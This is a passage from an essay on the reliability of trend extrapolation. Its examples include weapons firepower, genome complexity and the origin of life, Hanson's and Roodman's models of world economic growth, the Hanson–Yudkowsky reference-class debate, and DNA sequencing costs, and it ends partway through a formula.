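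An earlier test of the parent method on jet fighters was less encouraging. Inman, Anderson and Harmon's *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982* (2006) fitted the dates of 19 American fighters from before 1960 to four attributes, including top speed and payload. The R² was 0.943, about the same as for small arms. The paper then used the equation to predict when seven later fighters would first fly, based on their attributes. The predictions were wrong by between 4 and 8 years. Six of the aircraft flew later than predicted, and the seventh, the F-5E, flew about five years earlier. The F-5E's designers had sacrificed range, which wasn't among the four attributes, so the equation overestimated how advanced the aircraft was.

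### The forecast for 2050

Kott and colleagues also compared their forecast with current research. The quadratic curve reaches a log F of 6.97 in 2050, while the best weapon in their data has 6.18. Log F would therefore have to rise by about 0.80, which is roughly a sixfold improvement in F. They assumed that projectiles would become 10 percent faster and 80 percent heavier, and that computerized aiming would extend effective range by 70 percent. By their formula, these changes add 0.08, 0.16 and 0.54 to log F, for a total of 0.78.

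This check uses evidence from outside the trend, which Stine's forecast of near-infinite speed lacked. The close agreement is much less meaningful, because the researchers thought range might increase by anything from 50 to 100 percent, which would give totals from 0.65 to 0.95. They also used the fitted exponents to convert each improvement into log F, so the check depends on the same choice of curve as the forecast. They say only that the check makes the forecast more feasible, and don't predict that the research will succeed.

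Almost half of the forecast improvement of 0.80 consists of catching up with the curve. The curve passed 6.18 in about 1991 and had reached 6.53 by 2018, so every weapon in the data from after 1991 lies below it. Kott and colleagues treat this gap as progress still to come, but it could equally mean that the trend has slowed.

The check also assumes no major discontinuity in the technology. In his article on war technology, Kott argues that a trend like this depends on discontinuities, because the curve would flatten without a series of disruptive technologies. But he acknowledges in Defense One's *This Formula Predicts Soldier Firepower in 2050* (2019) that his model of the wider set of weapons can't predict advances, such as directed energy, that might change the trajectory.

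In the small-arms data, the source of a weapon's energy changes only once, from the archer's muscles to gunpowder. On the fitted measure, the handgonne of 1350 scores about a sixth as high as the longbow of 1180. An analyst who judged gunpowder weapons by their first examples would have expected the trend to end.

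## Genome complexity and the age of life

An analyst can also extrapolate a composite trend backward to estimate when something began. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, did this with the genetic complexity of living things and concluded that life began 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. The Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, so on this estimate life must have come from somewhere else.

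Alexei Sharov, a geneticist at the US National Institute on Aging, and Richard Gordon, a theoretical biologist, measure an organism's complexity by the length of its functional, non-redundant DNA in base pairs, the units of the DNA chain. Total length would be a poor measure because some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than humans, much of it repetitive. The data come from Sharov's earlier article (2006), *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*.

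| Group | Appeared (billion years ago) | Functional DNA (million base pairs) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria) | 3.5 | 0.5 | Smallest known genome |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 2.0 | 2.9 | Smallest known genome |
| Worms | 1.0 | 73 | 75% of a roundworm's genome |
| Fish | 0.5 | 133 | A third of a pufferfish's genome |
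| Mammals | 0.125 | 480 | 15% of a typical mammal's genome |

On a logarithmic scale these points lie close to a straight line,

log₁₀G = 8.64 + 0.89x,

where G is the functional length and x is the date in billions of years, negative for the past. G equals 1, a single base pair, when x = −8.64/0.89, or 9.7 billion years ago. The slope means that G doubles about every 340 million years. (Sharov and Gordon give 376 million, which doesn't match the published slope.) To get a margin of error, Sharov moved the two oldest points by up to 300 million years and a factor of two in size, which gave dates from 7 to 13 billion years ago.

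G doubled about 10 times from the first prokaryotes to mammals. Getting from one base pair to the first prokaryotes takes another 19 doublings, for which there are no data.

### Which organisms stand for which period

Nobody can sequence a cell that died 3.5 billion years ago, so a living species has to represent each period. Sharov reasoned that most lineages have gained DNA since they began, and that lineages whose genomes some constraint kept small show what early genomes were like. He therefore used the smallest genomes for the two oldest groups. These genomes belong to parasites, which may have lost genes that their hosts make unnecessary. Sharov acknowledged this but wanted a cautious estimate, and smaller early genomes make the line steeper and the estimated age of life lower.

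For the later groups, Sharov followed the lineage in which functional DNA grew fastest, which leads to mammals. Pigliucci (2013), in *Moore's law and the origin of life*, agrees with the biologist PZ Myers that this is cherry-picking and that including plants and fungi would disrupt the trend. Sharov had already explained that plants were left out because their genomes contain many duplicates and because the aim was to follow the leading lineages, which is a reasonable rule for an envelope (a curve through the highest values).

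The functional share of the genome is also uncertain. Only about 5 percent of the mammalian genome is conserved between mouse, rat and human. Sharov chose 15 percent because 12 to 20 percent of the genome lies in stretches without transposons, which are pieces of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. These stretches are probably functional, since transposons that land in functional DNA tend to disappear. Other researchers have since attributed functions to as much as 80 percent of the genome.

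In *Relationship between Genome Size and Organismal Complexity* (2019, a reprint of a 2010 article), Markov, Anisimov and Korotayev made different choices throughout. They used nine groups, each nested inside the one before, took the smallest whole genome in each, and excluded parasites that live inside cells. Refitting a straight line under these various choices gives the following dates.

| Data | Line reaches one base pair (billion years ago) |
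|---|---:|
| Sharov's five groups | 9.7 |
| With 5% of mammalian DNA functional | 10.4 |
| With 80% of mammalian DNA functional | 8.8 |
| With free-living microbes instead of parasites | 11.6 |
| With a flowering plant added | 10.0 |
| Without prokaryotes | 7.7 |
| Markov and colleagues' nine groups | 10.9 |

The date is surprisingly robust. Sharov's choice of parasites was cautious, and including a flowering plant makes little difference. None of these changes brings the date close to the age of the Earth.

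Jørgensen (2007), in *Evolution and exergy*, used a different measure, eco-exergy density, which assigns an energy value to a gram of living matter and the genetic information in it. Sharov and Gordon report that this measure puts the origin of life 5 to 6 billion years ago, which is still before the Earth formed but some 4 billion years later than their own estimate.

### Why the rate might have been constant

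Sharov and Gordon propose three feedbacks that would make a genome grow at a rate proportional to its size. First, genes help one another. For example, a gene that makes DNA copying more accurate protects every other gene, including those that appear later. Second, new genes usually arise when existing ones are duplicated or recombined, so a large genome has more raw material. Third, a complex organism has more kinds of cells and chemical reactions in which a new gene could be useful. Together these feedbacks give exponential growth, dG/dt = kG, where G is genome size and k is a constant.

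All three feedbacks need genes and a way of copying them. But in Sharov and Gordon's account, life began with small molecules on the surface of oil droplets in water, and copying from a template, which is how DNA replicates, came later. They estimate that cells based on RNA appeared about 2 billion years after life began, and cells as complex as the last common ancestor of all present life about 3 billion years after that. So the mechanisms that are supposed to explain the line's slope did not exist during the first part of the line.

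Sharov and Gordon acknowledge this and argue that the missing machinery made early evolution slower, which would make life even older. They also expect new mechanisms to speed up evolution. They write that when brains began to store information that genomes could not, brain size in the human lineage doubled about every 3 million years, roughly 100 times as fast as genome complexity.

The age of the universe, which they take to be 13.75 billion years, limits this reply. Their line puts the origin of life 6.2 billion years before the first prokaryotes on the chart, when the universe was only about 10.2 billion years old. If early growth was on average more than about 1.65 times slower than the line, life would have to have begun before the Big Bang.

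Eugene Koonin, a biologist at the US National Institutes of Health, raised a related problem as a reviewer of Sharov's 2006 article. Prokaryotes were the only organisms for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years of life on Earth, yet the chart has a single point for them, and Koonin knew of no evidence that their largest genomes grew during that time or since. The line therefore joins prokaryotes to later organisms that followed a different trend. Sharov replied that if prokaryotes had always gained complexity more slowly, life would simply be older. He estimated their growth by comparing the smallest genomes with the largest known today, which gives a doubling time of 756 million years for bacteria. At that rate, the 19 missing doublings would take 14.3 billion years and put the origin of life nearly 18 billion years ago. So the rate could have been constant only if early life, with none of the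 later machinery, gained complexity considerably faster than bacteria did.

### Checking a projection into the past

A backward projection has one advantage over a forecast, because the period it covers has already happened and may have left other evidence to check it against. Sharov and Gordon note that scientific publications doubled every 15 years from 1900 to 1960, and that extending this trend backward puts the origin of science in 1710, in Isaac Newton's lifetime. That date is at least 45 years, or three doublings, too late, because the first scientific journals appeared in 1665.

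The genome trend does worse when the prokaryotes are left out of the fit and used to test it. A line fitted to the four later groups predicts a genome of about 63,000 base pairs 3.5 billion years ago. Sharov's figure, from the smallest prokaryotes he could find, is eight times that.

More recent work on the last universal common ancestor, the population from which all present life descends, widens the gap. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* dates it to about 4.2 billion years ago and estimates that its genome had at least 2.5 million base pairs and encoded about 2,600 proteins. Sharov's line gives about 80,000 base pairs for that date, about a thirtieth of the estimated minimum. If this ancestor replaces the prokaryotes on the chart, the line reaches one base pair about 15 billion years ago, before the Big Bang.

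Such reconstructions remain disputed, as *The Unfinished Reconstructed Nature of the Last Universal Common Ancestor* describes. An early one by Kyrpides and colleagues found only 324 proteins. With the same amount of DNA per protein, that would still mean about 300,000 base pairs, four times what the line gives.

The shape of the curve matters far more than the choice of organisms. Markov and colleagues found that a curve with an accelerating growth rate fits better than a straight line, both for their own data and for Sharov's. With the values they give for Sharov's five points, this curve flattens out toward the past at about 6,000 base pairs, so it never reaches one. At 9.7 billion years ago, it still gives about 12,000. (A curve with three adjustable numbers ought to fit five points well.)

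Skladnev, Klykov and Kurakov (2013), in *Complication of Animal Genomes in the Course of the Evolution Slowed Down*, instead drew an S-shaped curve through Markov's nine points, with separate formulas for four phases. Extrapolated backward, their formula for the first phase reaches zero about 4.3 billion years ago, shortly after the Earth formed. That date is no more reliable than Sharov's, since the formula is based on two points. But with the same nine points, one curve puts the origin of life at 10.9 billion years ago and the other at 4.3 billion.

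Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, kept the straight line and challenged its precision. Errors in the dates of the groups tend to flatten a fitted line, which makes life look too old. The correction is to multiply the slope by

λ = 1 + σ_w²/σ_b²,

where σ_w is the typical dating error and σ_b is the spread of the true dates. With an error of 500 million years and a spread of 1.36 billion, λ is 1.14. The best estimate then drops to about 8.5 billion years, and the 95 percent prediction interval just includes 4.5 billion.

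This shows that the data can't exclude an origin on Earth, but it gives no reason to favor one. The corrected line itself would reach 4.5 billion years only if λ were about 2.7, which implies typical dating errors of 1.8 billion years. The interval is also wide enough to allow a present-day genome of 100,000 base pairs in the leading lineage. Marzban and colleagues agree that this is unlikely, but argue that a prediction interval doesn't rank the values inside it. One reviewer, Yuri Wolf, wanted a proper comparison of how likely the two ages were, and regarded the paper mainly as a useful tutorial on regression.

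### An older origin or a faster start

If life began on Earth and its common ancestor had 2.5 million base pairs 4.2 billion years ago, functional DNA doubled about 21 times in 300 million years, or once every 14 million years. That is about 24 times as fast as the rate given by Sharov's line. Sharov finds it implausible that complexity rose so fast and then slowed so abruptly. He and Gordon prefer to keep the line's slower rate and conclude that bacterial spores reached the Earth from another planetary system (panspermia). They infer that intelligent life takes about 10 billion years to evolve and is therefore only now appearing in the universe.

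Most of their critics draw the opposite conclusion, that early evolution worked differently. Koonin and Michael Galperin suggested in 2003 that it was fast because the first organisms had little competition, so selection favored new functions instead of merely preserving old ones. Sharov answered that selection can produce novelty even while preserving a function, for instance by making the function more reliable. He added that rapid change in the fossil record needn't mean rapid growth in complexity. Both points are fair reasons to doubt a fast start, but neither is evidence of a constant rate.

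Evidence from later evolution makes bursts more believable. Wolf and Koonin (2013), in *Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution*, argue that genomes typically grow in short, explosive phases and then shrink over much longer ones. *Macroevolutionary dynamics of gene family gain and loss along multicellular eukaryotic lineages* reports a similar pattern in the variety of gene families, which rises to a peak and then falls. If genomes usually evolve this way, those of the smallest living prokaryotes shrank over a long time, and Sharov had no good reason to use them to represent the genomes of the first prokaryotes.

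Another reviewer, Chris Adami, whose definition of complexity Sharov had borrowed, called the article "an example of how not to analyze data." He also argued that life can't have begun with a few nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, so complexity must have jumped from zero to some minimum at the start. Such a jump would shorten the history. But Sharov's line gives 43,000 base pairs when the Earth formed, so an origin on Earth requires either a jump to an implausibly large first organism or a smaller jump followed by faster early growth than the line shows.

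Like a forecast that runs past the current mechanism, the case for panspermia lacks a reason for the growth rate that applies both before and after the mechanism changed. In computing, the earlier costs are known, so this kind of extrapolation can be checked. Someone who extended Nordhaus's postwar growth rate back to 1900 would overestimate the cost of computing then by a factor of more than 100 million. Electronic computers can't explain the trend among clerks and adding machines, just as gene duplication can't explain a trend among molecules that had no genes.

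Koonin was willing to consider panspermia on equal terms with an origin on Earth, but saw no support for it in the genome data. Sharov proposed testing it directly by looking for bacteria elsewhere in the solar system that use the same DNA and RNA and read them in a similar way. Finding them would be hard to interpret because, as he and Gordon note, life may also have traveled between Earth and Mars. The two kept working on the question after the criticism and edited a book on it, *Habitability of the Universe before Earth* (2017).

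## Eras of world economic growth

Some analysts describe the history of the world economy as a series of separate mechanisms, others as one accelerating process. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) takes the first view and divides the past two million years into three eras, hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady doubling time. From the differences between them, Hanson concluded that a fourth era could begin within a century, with the economy doubling about every two weeks.

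The version that Hanson revised in May 2000 uses 54 estimates of world output. To join two eras with outputs x and y, he used the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

The faster era takes over abruptly when a is large and very slowly when a is close to zero. The fit gave a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for land and labor, and a = 0.094 for the much more gradual change to industry. Hanson also treated the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier era. The speeds and growth factors below follow from his figures.

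| Era | Became dominant | Doubling time | Speed relative to the era before | Growth during the era |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – | 65,000-fold (brain size) |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 152 times | 480-fold |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 246 times | 190-fold |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 times | 590-fold by 2000 |

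Hanson assumed that the next change would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three earlier speedups gives a new doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In one illustration, the new era first affects growth noticeably in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson admitted that this sounds fantastic but pointed out that a forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

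Hanson also suggested why such changes might recur. A faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or a larger economy may make more attempts to find one. The new way could then exist on a small scale long before it affects total growth. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He noted that computer hardware was doubling every one to two years. If hardware growth is the early sign of the next era, though, it suggests that the economy will double every year or two instead of every two weeks.

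### How much the eras can support

There are only three speedups, and one of them compares brain size with economic output, which Hanson acknowledged are not directly comparable. That leaves two, and on his fit the second transition was only half complete in 2020. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he added the expansion of the universe as a fifth era. This gives another ratio, but the expansion of the universe is even less related to economic output than brain size is.

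Hanson also fitted the data with a simple sum of four exponentials. It has as many adjustable parameters as his preferred version and almost the same average error, 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. But it divides modern history into one era in which the economy doubled every 58 years and another in which it doubled every 15. Growth then sped up by factors of about 267, 15 and 4 in the last three transitions, and a next speedup within that range could bring the doubling time to between about three weeks and four years. Hanson preferred the other version partly because he could find no natural interpretation for the 58-year era.

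The predicted date of the next era depends on how output is measured. By 2000, industry had increased output more than hunting or farming had, so by extrapolation the next era should already have begun, in 1976 or 1996. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson wrote that the world was perhaps overdue for another transition. But the output series comes from the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998), who "somewhat arbitrarily" added a fourfold increase in output per person since 1800 to allow for new kinds of goods. Without that adjustment, and with the rest of the fit unchanged, industry had raised output only about 150-fold by 2000, less than either earlier era had, so the next era was not yet due.

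Hanson tested both versions on data from before 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth over the next century and his preferred version predicted 22-fold, compared with 37-fold in DeLong's series. However, no new era began in the twentieth century, so this tested only forecasting within the industrial era.

Forecasting industry from the earlier eras is a harder test. The speedups of 152 and 246 give doubling times of 6.0 and 3.7 years, reasonably close to the fitted 6.3. The predicted date is much less accurate. If farming had lasted as many doublings as hunting, industry would have become dominant around the year 3200, about 1,200 years later than in Hanson's fit.

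Even a doubling time of 6.3 years is doubtful, because it means growth of 11.6 percent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Halfway through a transition, the growth rate is the average of the two eras' rates, so the fit implies growth of about 5.7 percent in 2020 and more afterward. The World Bank put actual growth in 2025 at 2.7 percent, and the Bank of Canada (2026) expects the world's potential output to grow by about 3.1 percent a year until 2029. DeLong's allowance for new goods would add about 0.7 percentage points, far too little to close the gap.

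### One accelerating process

David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, and the technical paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single process to a similar record. Leaving out random shocks and a constant term, his equation is

growth rate = s × Y^B,

where Y is world output, s sets the overall speed and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. This is the earlier equation dP/dt = k × P^a with a = 1 + B. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling then takes about 68 percent as long as the one before, and output becomes infinite in finite time. The median date is 2047. The model gives a chance of about 10^−69 that this never happens, but that figure assumes the model is right.

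Roodman takes the result as a reason to think the steady growth of the past two centuries may be unstable and could give way to a great acceleration, most plausibly because of AI, or to a collapse. He doesn't expect output to become infinite.

The economic argument for a single process starts from the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. A larger economy supports more people, who find more ideas, which make the economy larger. Roodman argues that this feedback explains accelerating growth more easily than economists can explain steady growth, which they usually assume in their models rather than derive.

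Tom Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* considers why growth has not kept accelerating since about 1880. If new ideas become harder to find, steady growth needs a growing population, and acceleration needs more output to lead to more people. More output stopped leading to more people as birth rates fell in richer countries, so Roodman's single curve also spans a change of mechanism. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that advanced AI could create a similar loop, because the economy could use its output to build machines that do the work of people. Population estimates for ancient Egypt and Rome are not evidence for this claim, though it may be true.

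So far, growth has been slower than Roodman's curve. Without random shocks, a curve that becomes infinite in 2047 grows by about 6.7 percent in 2019 and 9 percent in 2026. If output instead grew by 3 percent a year from 2019 to 2026, the same equation now gives a date of about 2051. A similar population curve, which Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960, becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population is now growing by less than 1 percent a year.

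Roodman's curve implies that the growth rate should already be rising, whereas under the model of sudden new eras it could stay flat until a year or two before the change. Steady growth of about 3 percent is therefore evidence against Roodman's curve, but it is little evidence for or against a coming new era.

The forecasts differ less over a longer period because, as Roodman points out, a continuing series of Hanson's eras would also lead to infinity. Suppose that each era lasts nine doublings and is 150 times as fast as the one before. An era that doubles output every two weeks would last 18 weeks, the next would last about 20 hours, and the one after that about 8 minutes.

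### Garfinkel's criticism of the early data

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) found very little support for the claim that growth had been accelerating continuously since the start of farming. Much of the early data is close to made up. The economist Michael Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC, often reused by other researchers, seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) calls the method behind all six population datasets it considers "educated guess-work".

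DeLong calculated early output from population, using an assumption about how income affected population growth. He explains in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), a reprint of his original account, that most population estimates agree closely except around 5000 BC, when one differs from the others by a factor of about eight. Hanson places the transition to farming at almost exactly that time.

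Much smaller errors can reverse the trend. One common series gives a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Population therefore doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years afterward. If the population in AD 1 were 255 million instead, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth would have slowed.

Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but sees almost no evidence that this continued an older acceleration. The rise could have been a single change, which would give less reason to expect another. Among the alternatives to continuous acceleration, he finds it most likely that growth in each earlier era was messy rather than neatly exponential, with a rough upper limit on its rate.

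In a reply, Roodman objects that Garfinkel mainly tests whether B equals 1, although any B above zero leads to infinity. But he agrees that growth may accelerate in episodes, which may all be over. When he fitted his own model to data from before 1700, it gave only about a 10 percent chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration more strongly. He argued that if the early data are worthless, they can't support separate eras either, and that much of the appeal of those eras comes from popular accounts of history. A model with three exponentials also has more adjustable numbers. He added that growth has accelerated continuously since 1500, when the data become better. That is a good argument for the period up to the mid-twentieth century, but growth has been slower since the 1970s than in the two decades before, and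 the data for those years are the best available.

Nielsen (2017), in *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, goes further and denies that there were separate eras. Nielsen plots 1/Y against time, which turns a curve with B = 1 into a straight line. The economic data follow such a line until recently, then move to a slower path. But this chart makes modern changes hard to see. If output starts at 1, growth from 10 to 100 moves the point only from 0.1 to 0.01.

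### Hanson and Yudkowsky on similar cases

If neither fit is decisive, the question remains whether the next change in growth is similar enough to the past ones to use them as a reference class. Hanson debated this in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the risks of AI.

Both used a distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An inside view starts from the details of a case, and an outside view starts from the statistics of similar cases. People planning a project tend to be too optimistic when they rely on the details. Hanson argued that almost everyone writing about advanced AI was making this mistake, and proposed four earlier transitions as the reference class: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Early adopters had gained a smaller advantage with each of these transitions (Britain, for example, gained little relative to the rest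 of western Europe), so he thought it unlikely that a single AI would take over the world.

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky objected to extending a pattern past a change in what produced it. Moore's law, for example, depends on engineers who think at human speed. If minds a million times as fast designed the chips, Yudkowsky would expect faster progress, but wouldn't try to say how much faster. One reader answered that computers already did a growing share of chip design without shortening the doubling time, because each generation of chips was harder to design. This is a reasonable warning against assuming a huge speedup, but those computers were helping human engineers, and Yudkowsky was talking about replacing them.

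Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that whether two things are similar depends on the question. A mask with the same color and texture as a hammer resembles it as a wall decoration, but not as something to carry in a toolbox. For questions about growth, Hanson trusted concepts from economics, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. He thought that by those standards, farming and industry were relevantly similar to the creation of machine minds.

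Yudkowsky answered in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category nearly settles the conclusion in advance. He contrasted two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. The first is to generalize from other humans it has killed. The second is to reason from the fact that a chemical in it disrupts the connection between nerves and muscles, which would work even if nobody had seen a person drink hemlock.

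Hanson is right that causal stories can go wrong. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky gave neural networks as an example of a bad analogy, arguing that nobody should expect one to think merely because it resembles a brain in some respects. Neural networks later became the basis of the most capable AI systems. A forecaster who had dismissed them on his advice would have done badly, though Yudkowsky could still say that the resemblance alone didn't make them work.

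Yudkowsky has the better argument about these particular transitions. Economists have tested their theories of growth mostly on industrial economies, where there are many cases, and they couldn't test in the same way whether one change of era resembles the next. When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series didn't continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. This is a much more modest claim than the one in his paper, where he wrote that a dramatic change within a century was hard to avoid if one took the model seriously.

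A reader of *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* suggested testing whether cases are what statisticians call exchangeable, meaning that a forecaster would give the same probabilities if their order were shuffled. Last year's Christmas shopping and this year's are roughly exchangeable, but Hanson's eras aren't, because each grows out of the one before and has much faster economic growth. The ratios between the growth rates of successive eras might be exchangeable, but there are only three of them.

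Yudkowsky later called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he describes a reader who had grouped an AI-driven transformation with beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which had supposedly been wrong. Hanson's reference class led to the opposite forecast. Yudkowsky had made a related point in a 2005 exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, where he said that people who already have an answer in mind tend to choose cases that support it. He wanted to reserve the term "outside view" for questions where people had already tried nearly the same thing a dozen times. In a comment on the later post, Hanson answered that inside and outside views differ in degree, and that the important question is how well-grounded the chosen concepts are.

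Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, argued in 2021 that people should stop using the term "outside view" because it had come to cover trend extrapolation, analogies, deference to experts and even a general suspicion of strange claims. The evidence that reference classes improve forecasts doesn't automatically apply to any of these. Kokotajlo also warned against collecting several supposed outside views and weighting them by intuition, as if forecasting tournaments had shown that this works.

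### One question from three reference classes

Will the world economy grow by at least 30 percent in any single year by 2043?

One possible reference class is the years since 1960. Growth stayed below 7 percent each year, and *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (Liu and McKibbin, 2025) finds broad agreement that growth per person will continue to slow. On this basis the chance is well under 1 percent. The class has plenty of cases, but they all come from one era, and a forecaster in 1700 who used the same method would have ruled out modern growth.

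Another class is changes of era. In Hanson's sum of four exponentials, the next era begins in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier era sets the length of the present one. Of the three dates still ahead, one falls before 2043. Three of his four possible doubling times would give annual growth above 30 percent, and the fourth, four years, would give 19 percent. Weighting the dates and the doubling times equally gives a chance of 1/3 × 3/4, or 25 percent, that growth exceeds 30 percent by 2043. Allowing for Hanson's estimate of the chance that the series does not continue reduces this to between 13 and 19 percent. In his preferred model, if an era's length depends on how many times output doubles during it, the next era begins in 2067, 2075 or 2120, so the chance by 2043 is zero.

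The third class treats the whole record since 10,000 BC as one process. Davidson reports that Roodman's model gives a 50 percent chance, though slow growth since 2019 should lower it somewhat. This class uses far more history than the other two, but much of that history is guesswork, and higher output no longer leads to faster population growth.

A forecaster who weighted the three answers of 0, 16 and 50 percent equally would get 22 percent. Adding the failed prophecies of a new world as a fourth class would reduce this to about 17 percent, without any new information about the economy.

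## DNA sequencing and tests on many technologies

There have been too few economic eras to show how reliable trend forecasts are. Technology costs allow better tests because many products have decades of price records for hindcasts. One of these records, the cost of sequencing a human genome, also spans a change of mechanism.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) collected these costs from the sequencing centers it funds. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the figures up to October 2007 are for Sanger sequencing, which reads DNA in stretches of 500 to 600 bases (the letters of the genetic code). The figures from January 2008 onward are for second-generation machines, most of which read only 75 to 150 bases at a time but read vast numbers of stretches in parallel.

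In the table below, the actual costs up to 2015 come from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, and the last one comes from HolonIQ's *Average cost of sequencing a human genome, 2001-2022 (USD Millions)* (2023). The third column extends the average rate of decline between September 2001 and October 2007.

| Date | Actual cost per genome | Sanger trend extended | Forecast too high by |
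|---|---:|---:|---:|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | – | – |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | – | – |
| January 2008 | $3.1 million | $6.4 million | 2 times |
| October 2008 | $343,000 | $4.7 million | 14 times |
| October 2009 | $70,300 | $3.1 million | 43 times |
| October 2012 | $6,620 | $851,000 | 129 times |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | $237,000 | 191 times |
| 2022 | $525 | $14,400 | 27 times |

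(Wetterstrand and LoTempio print $562 for May 2022, but their later per-genome figures seem to have slipped down by three rows. The difference doesn't matter here.)

Under Sanger sequencing, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by about 35 percent a year. An analyst who extended that trend from October 2007 would have forecast a cost of about $850,000 five years later, but the actual cost was about $6,600. The forecast for 2022 would have been closer because the cost fell by an average of only 23 percent a year after 2012.

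Forecasts of the 2022 cost made after the new machines arrived would have been worse than the one from 2007, despite using more recent data. From October 2007 to October 2011, the cost of sequencing a genome halved about every five months. Extending that trend to 2022 gives about a hundredth of a cent. Using the whole record since 2001 gives 39 cents, which is still 1,300 times too low.

As with rockets in 1953, the successor already existed while the old trend continued. In 2005 the centers began reporting which kinds of sequencing machines they had, and NHGRI often collected figures on new machines before they went into production. A forecaster who asked the centers about the new machines would have had good reason to expect a sharp drop in prices, but could hardly have learned this from Sanger prices.

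### What the price of a genome includes

The cost per genome is an estimate. NHGRI calculated it as

cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage,

where 3,000 is the size of a human genome in millions of bases and coverage is the average number of times the machines read each base. Shorter stretches are harder to piece together, so NHGRI assumed a coverage of 6 for Sanger sequencing, 10 for the first second-generation machines and 30 from April 2008. This makes the break in the trend look smaller. Between October 2007 and October 2011 the cost per genome fell about 900-fold, while the cost of reading a million bases fell more than 4,000-fold.

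The break also looks larger because the figures since 2008 have assumed that researchers already have a reference human genome to line up the short stretches of DNA against. Without one, they would need more coverage. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say the $1,000 genome is really a $1,000 alignment. The Human Genome Project, which produced the reference, cost $2.7 billion.

This is good evidence that one technology descended from the other. It also means the chart joins the prices of two different products. Similarly, some computing charts switch to shorter numbers or simpler calculations partway along.

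The figures also leave out quality control, technology development and most of the analysis that follows sequencing, so real projects could cost considerably more. The dog genome, published in 2005 and similar in size to the human one, cost about $30 million over the life of the project, while the chart's estimate for October 2005 was $13.8 million. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) notes that the data are not adjusted for inflation, but inflation is trivial compared with a 180,000-fold fall in cost.

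### Steps instead of S-curves

In a 2005 study of 14 technologies in four markets, the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis found that performance tended to move in steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp jumps, rather than along the S-curve usually assumed for each technology. The paths of rival technologies could cross several times or never cross, whereas in the usual picture a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead.

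If the performance paths of two technologies never cross, the newer one either started ahead and stayed there, or started behind and never caught up. So forecasters can't assume that a successor will start out inferior. It may also be better on one measure and worse on another. Second-generation sequencing, for example, entered NHGRI's record at about a quarter of the Sanger price per million bases, but it read much shorter stretches of DNA.

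The next technology to lead a composite trend can be one that people have already dismissed. Sood and Tellis give an example from electric lighting. Gas-discharge lamps stopped improving and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which got better every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. An analyst would have been wrong to treat the transition to arc discharge as complete, or to take the long plateau in gas discharge for a ceiling.

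Genome sequencing costs also moved in steps without a change of mechanism. The cost barely changed between April 2012 ($5,901) and October 2014 ($5,731). Between April and July 2015 it dropped from $4,211 to $1,363, when centers began using a system that ran many machines in parallel with largely the same chemistry as before. It then stayed between about $1,000 and $1,850 for more than three years. A sudden drop in cost is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism changed.

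S-curves have also done poorly as forecasting tools. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared them with a simple statistical model that projects a series from its own recent behavior. The two were about equally accurate for most technologies, but for a few emerging ones the S-curve's percentage error was roughly a hundred times larger. The paper recommends the simple model, but it measured progress by the number of scientific publications in each field, which can rise even when performance doesn't.

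### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large the errors of a trend forecast should be. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift,

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

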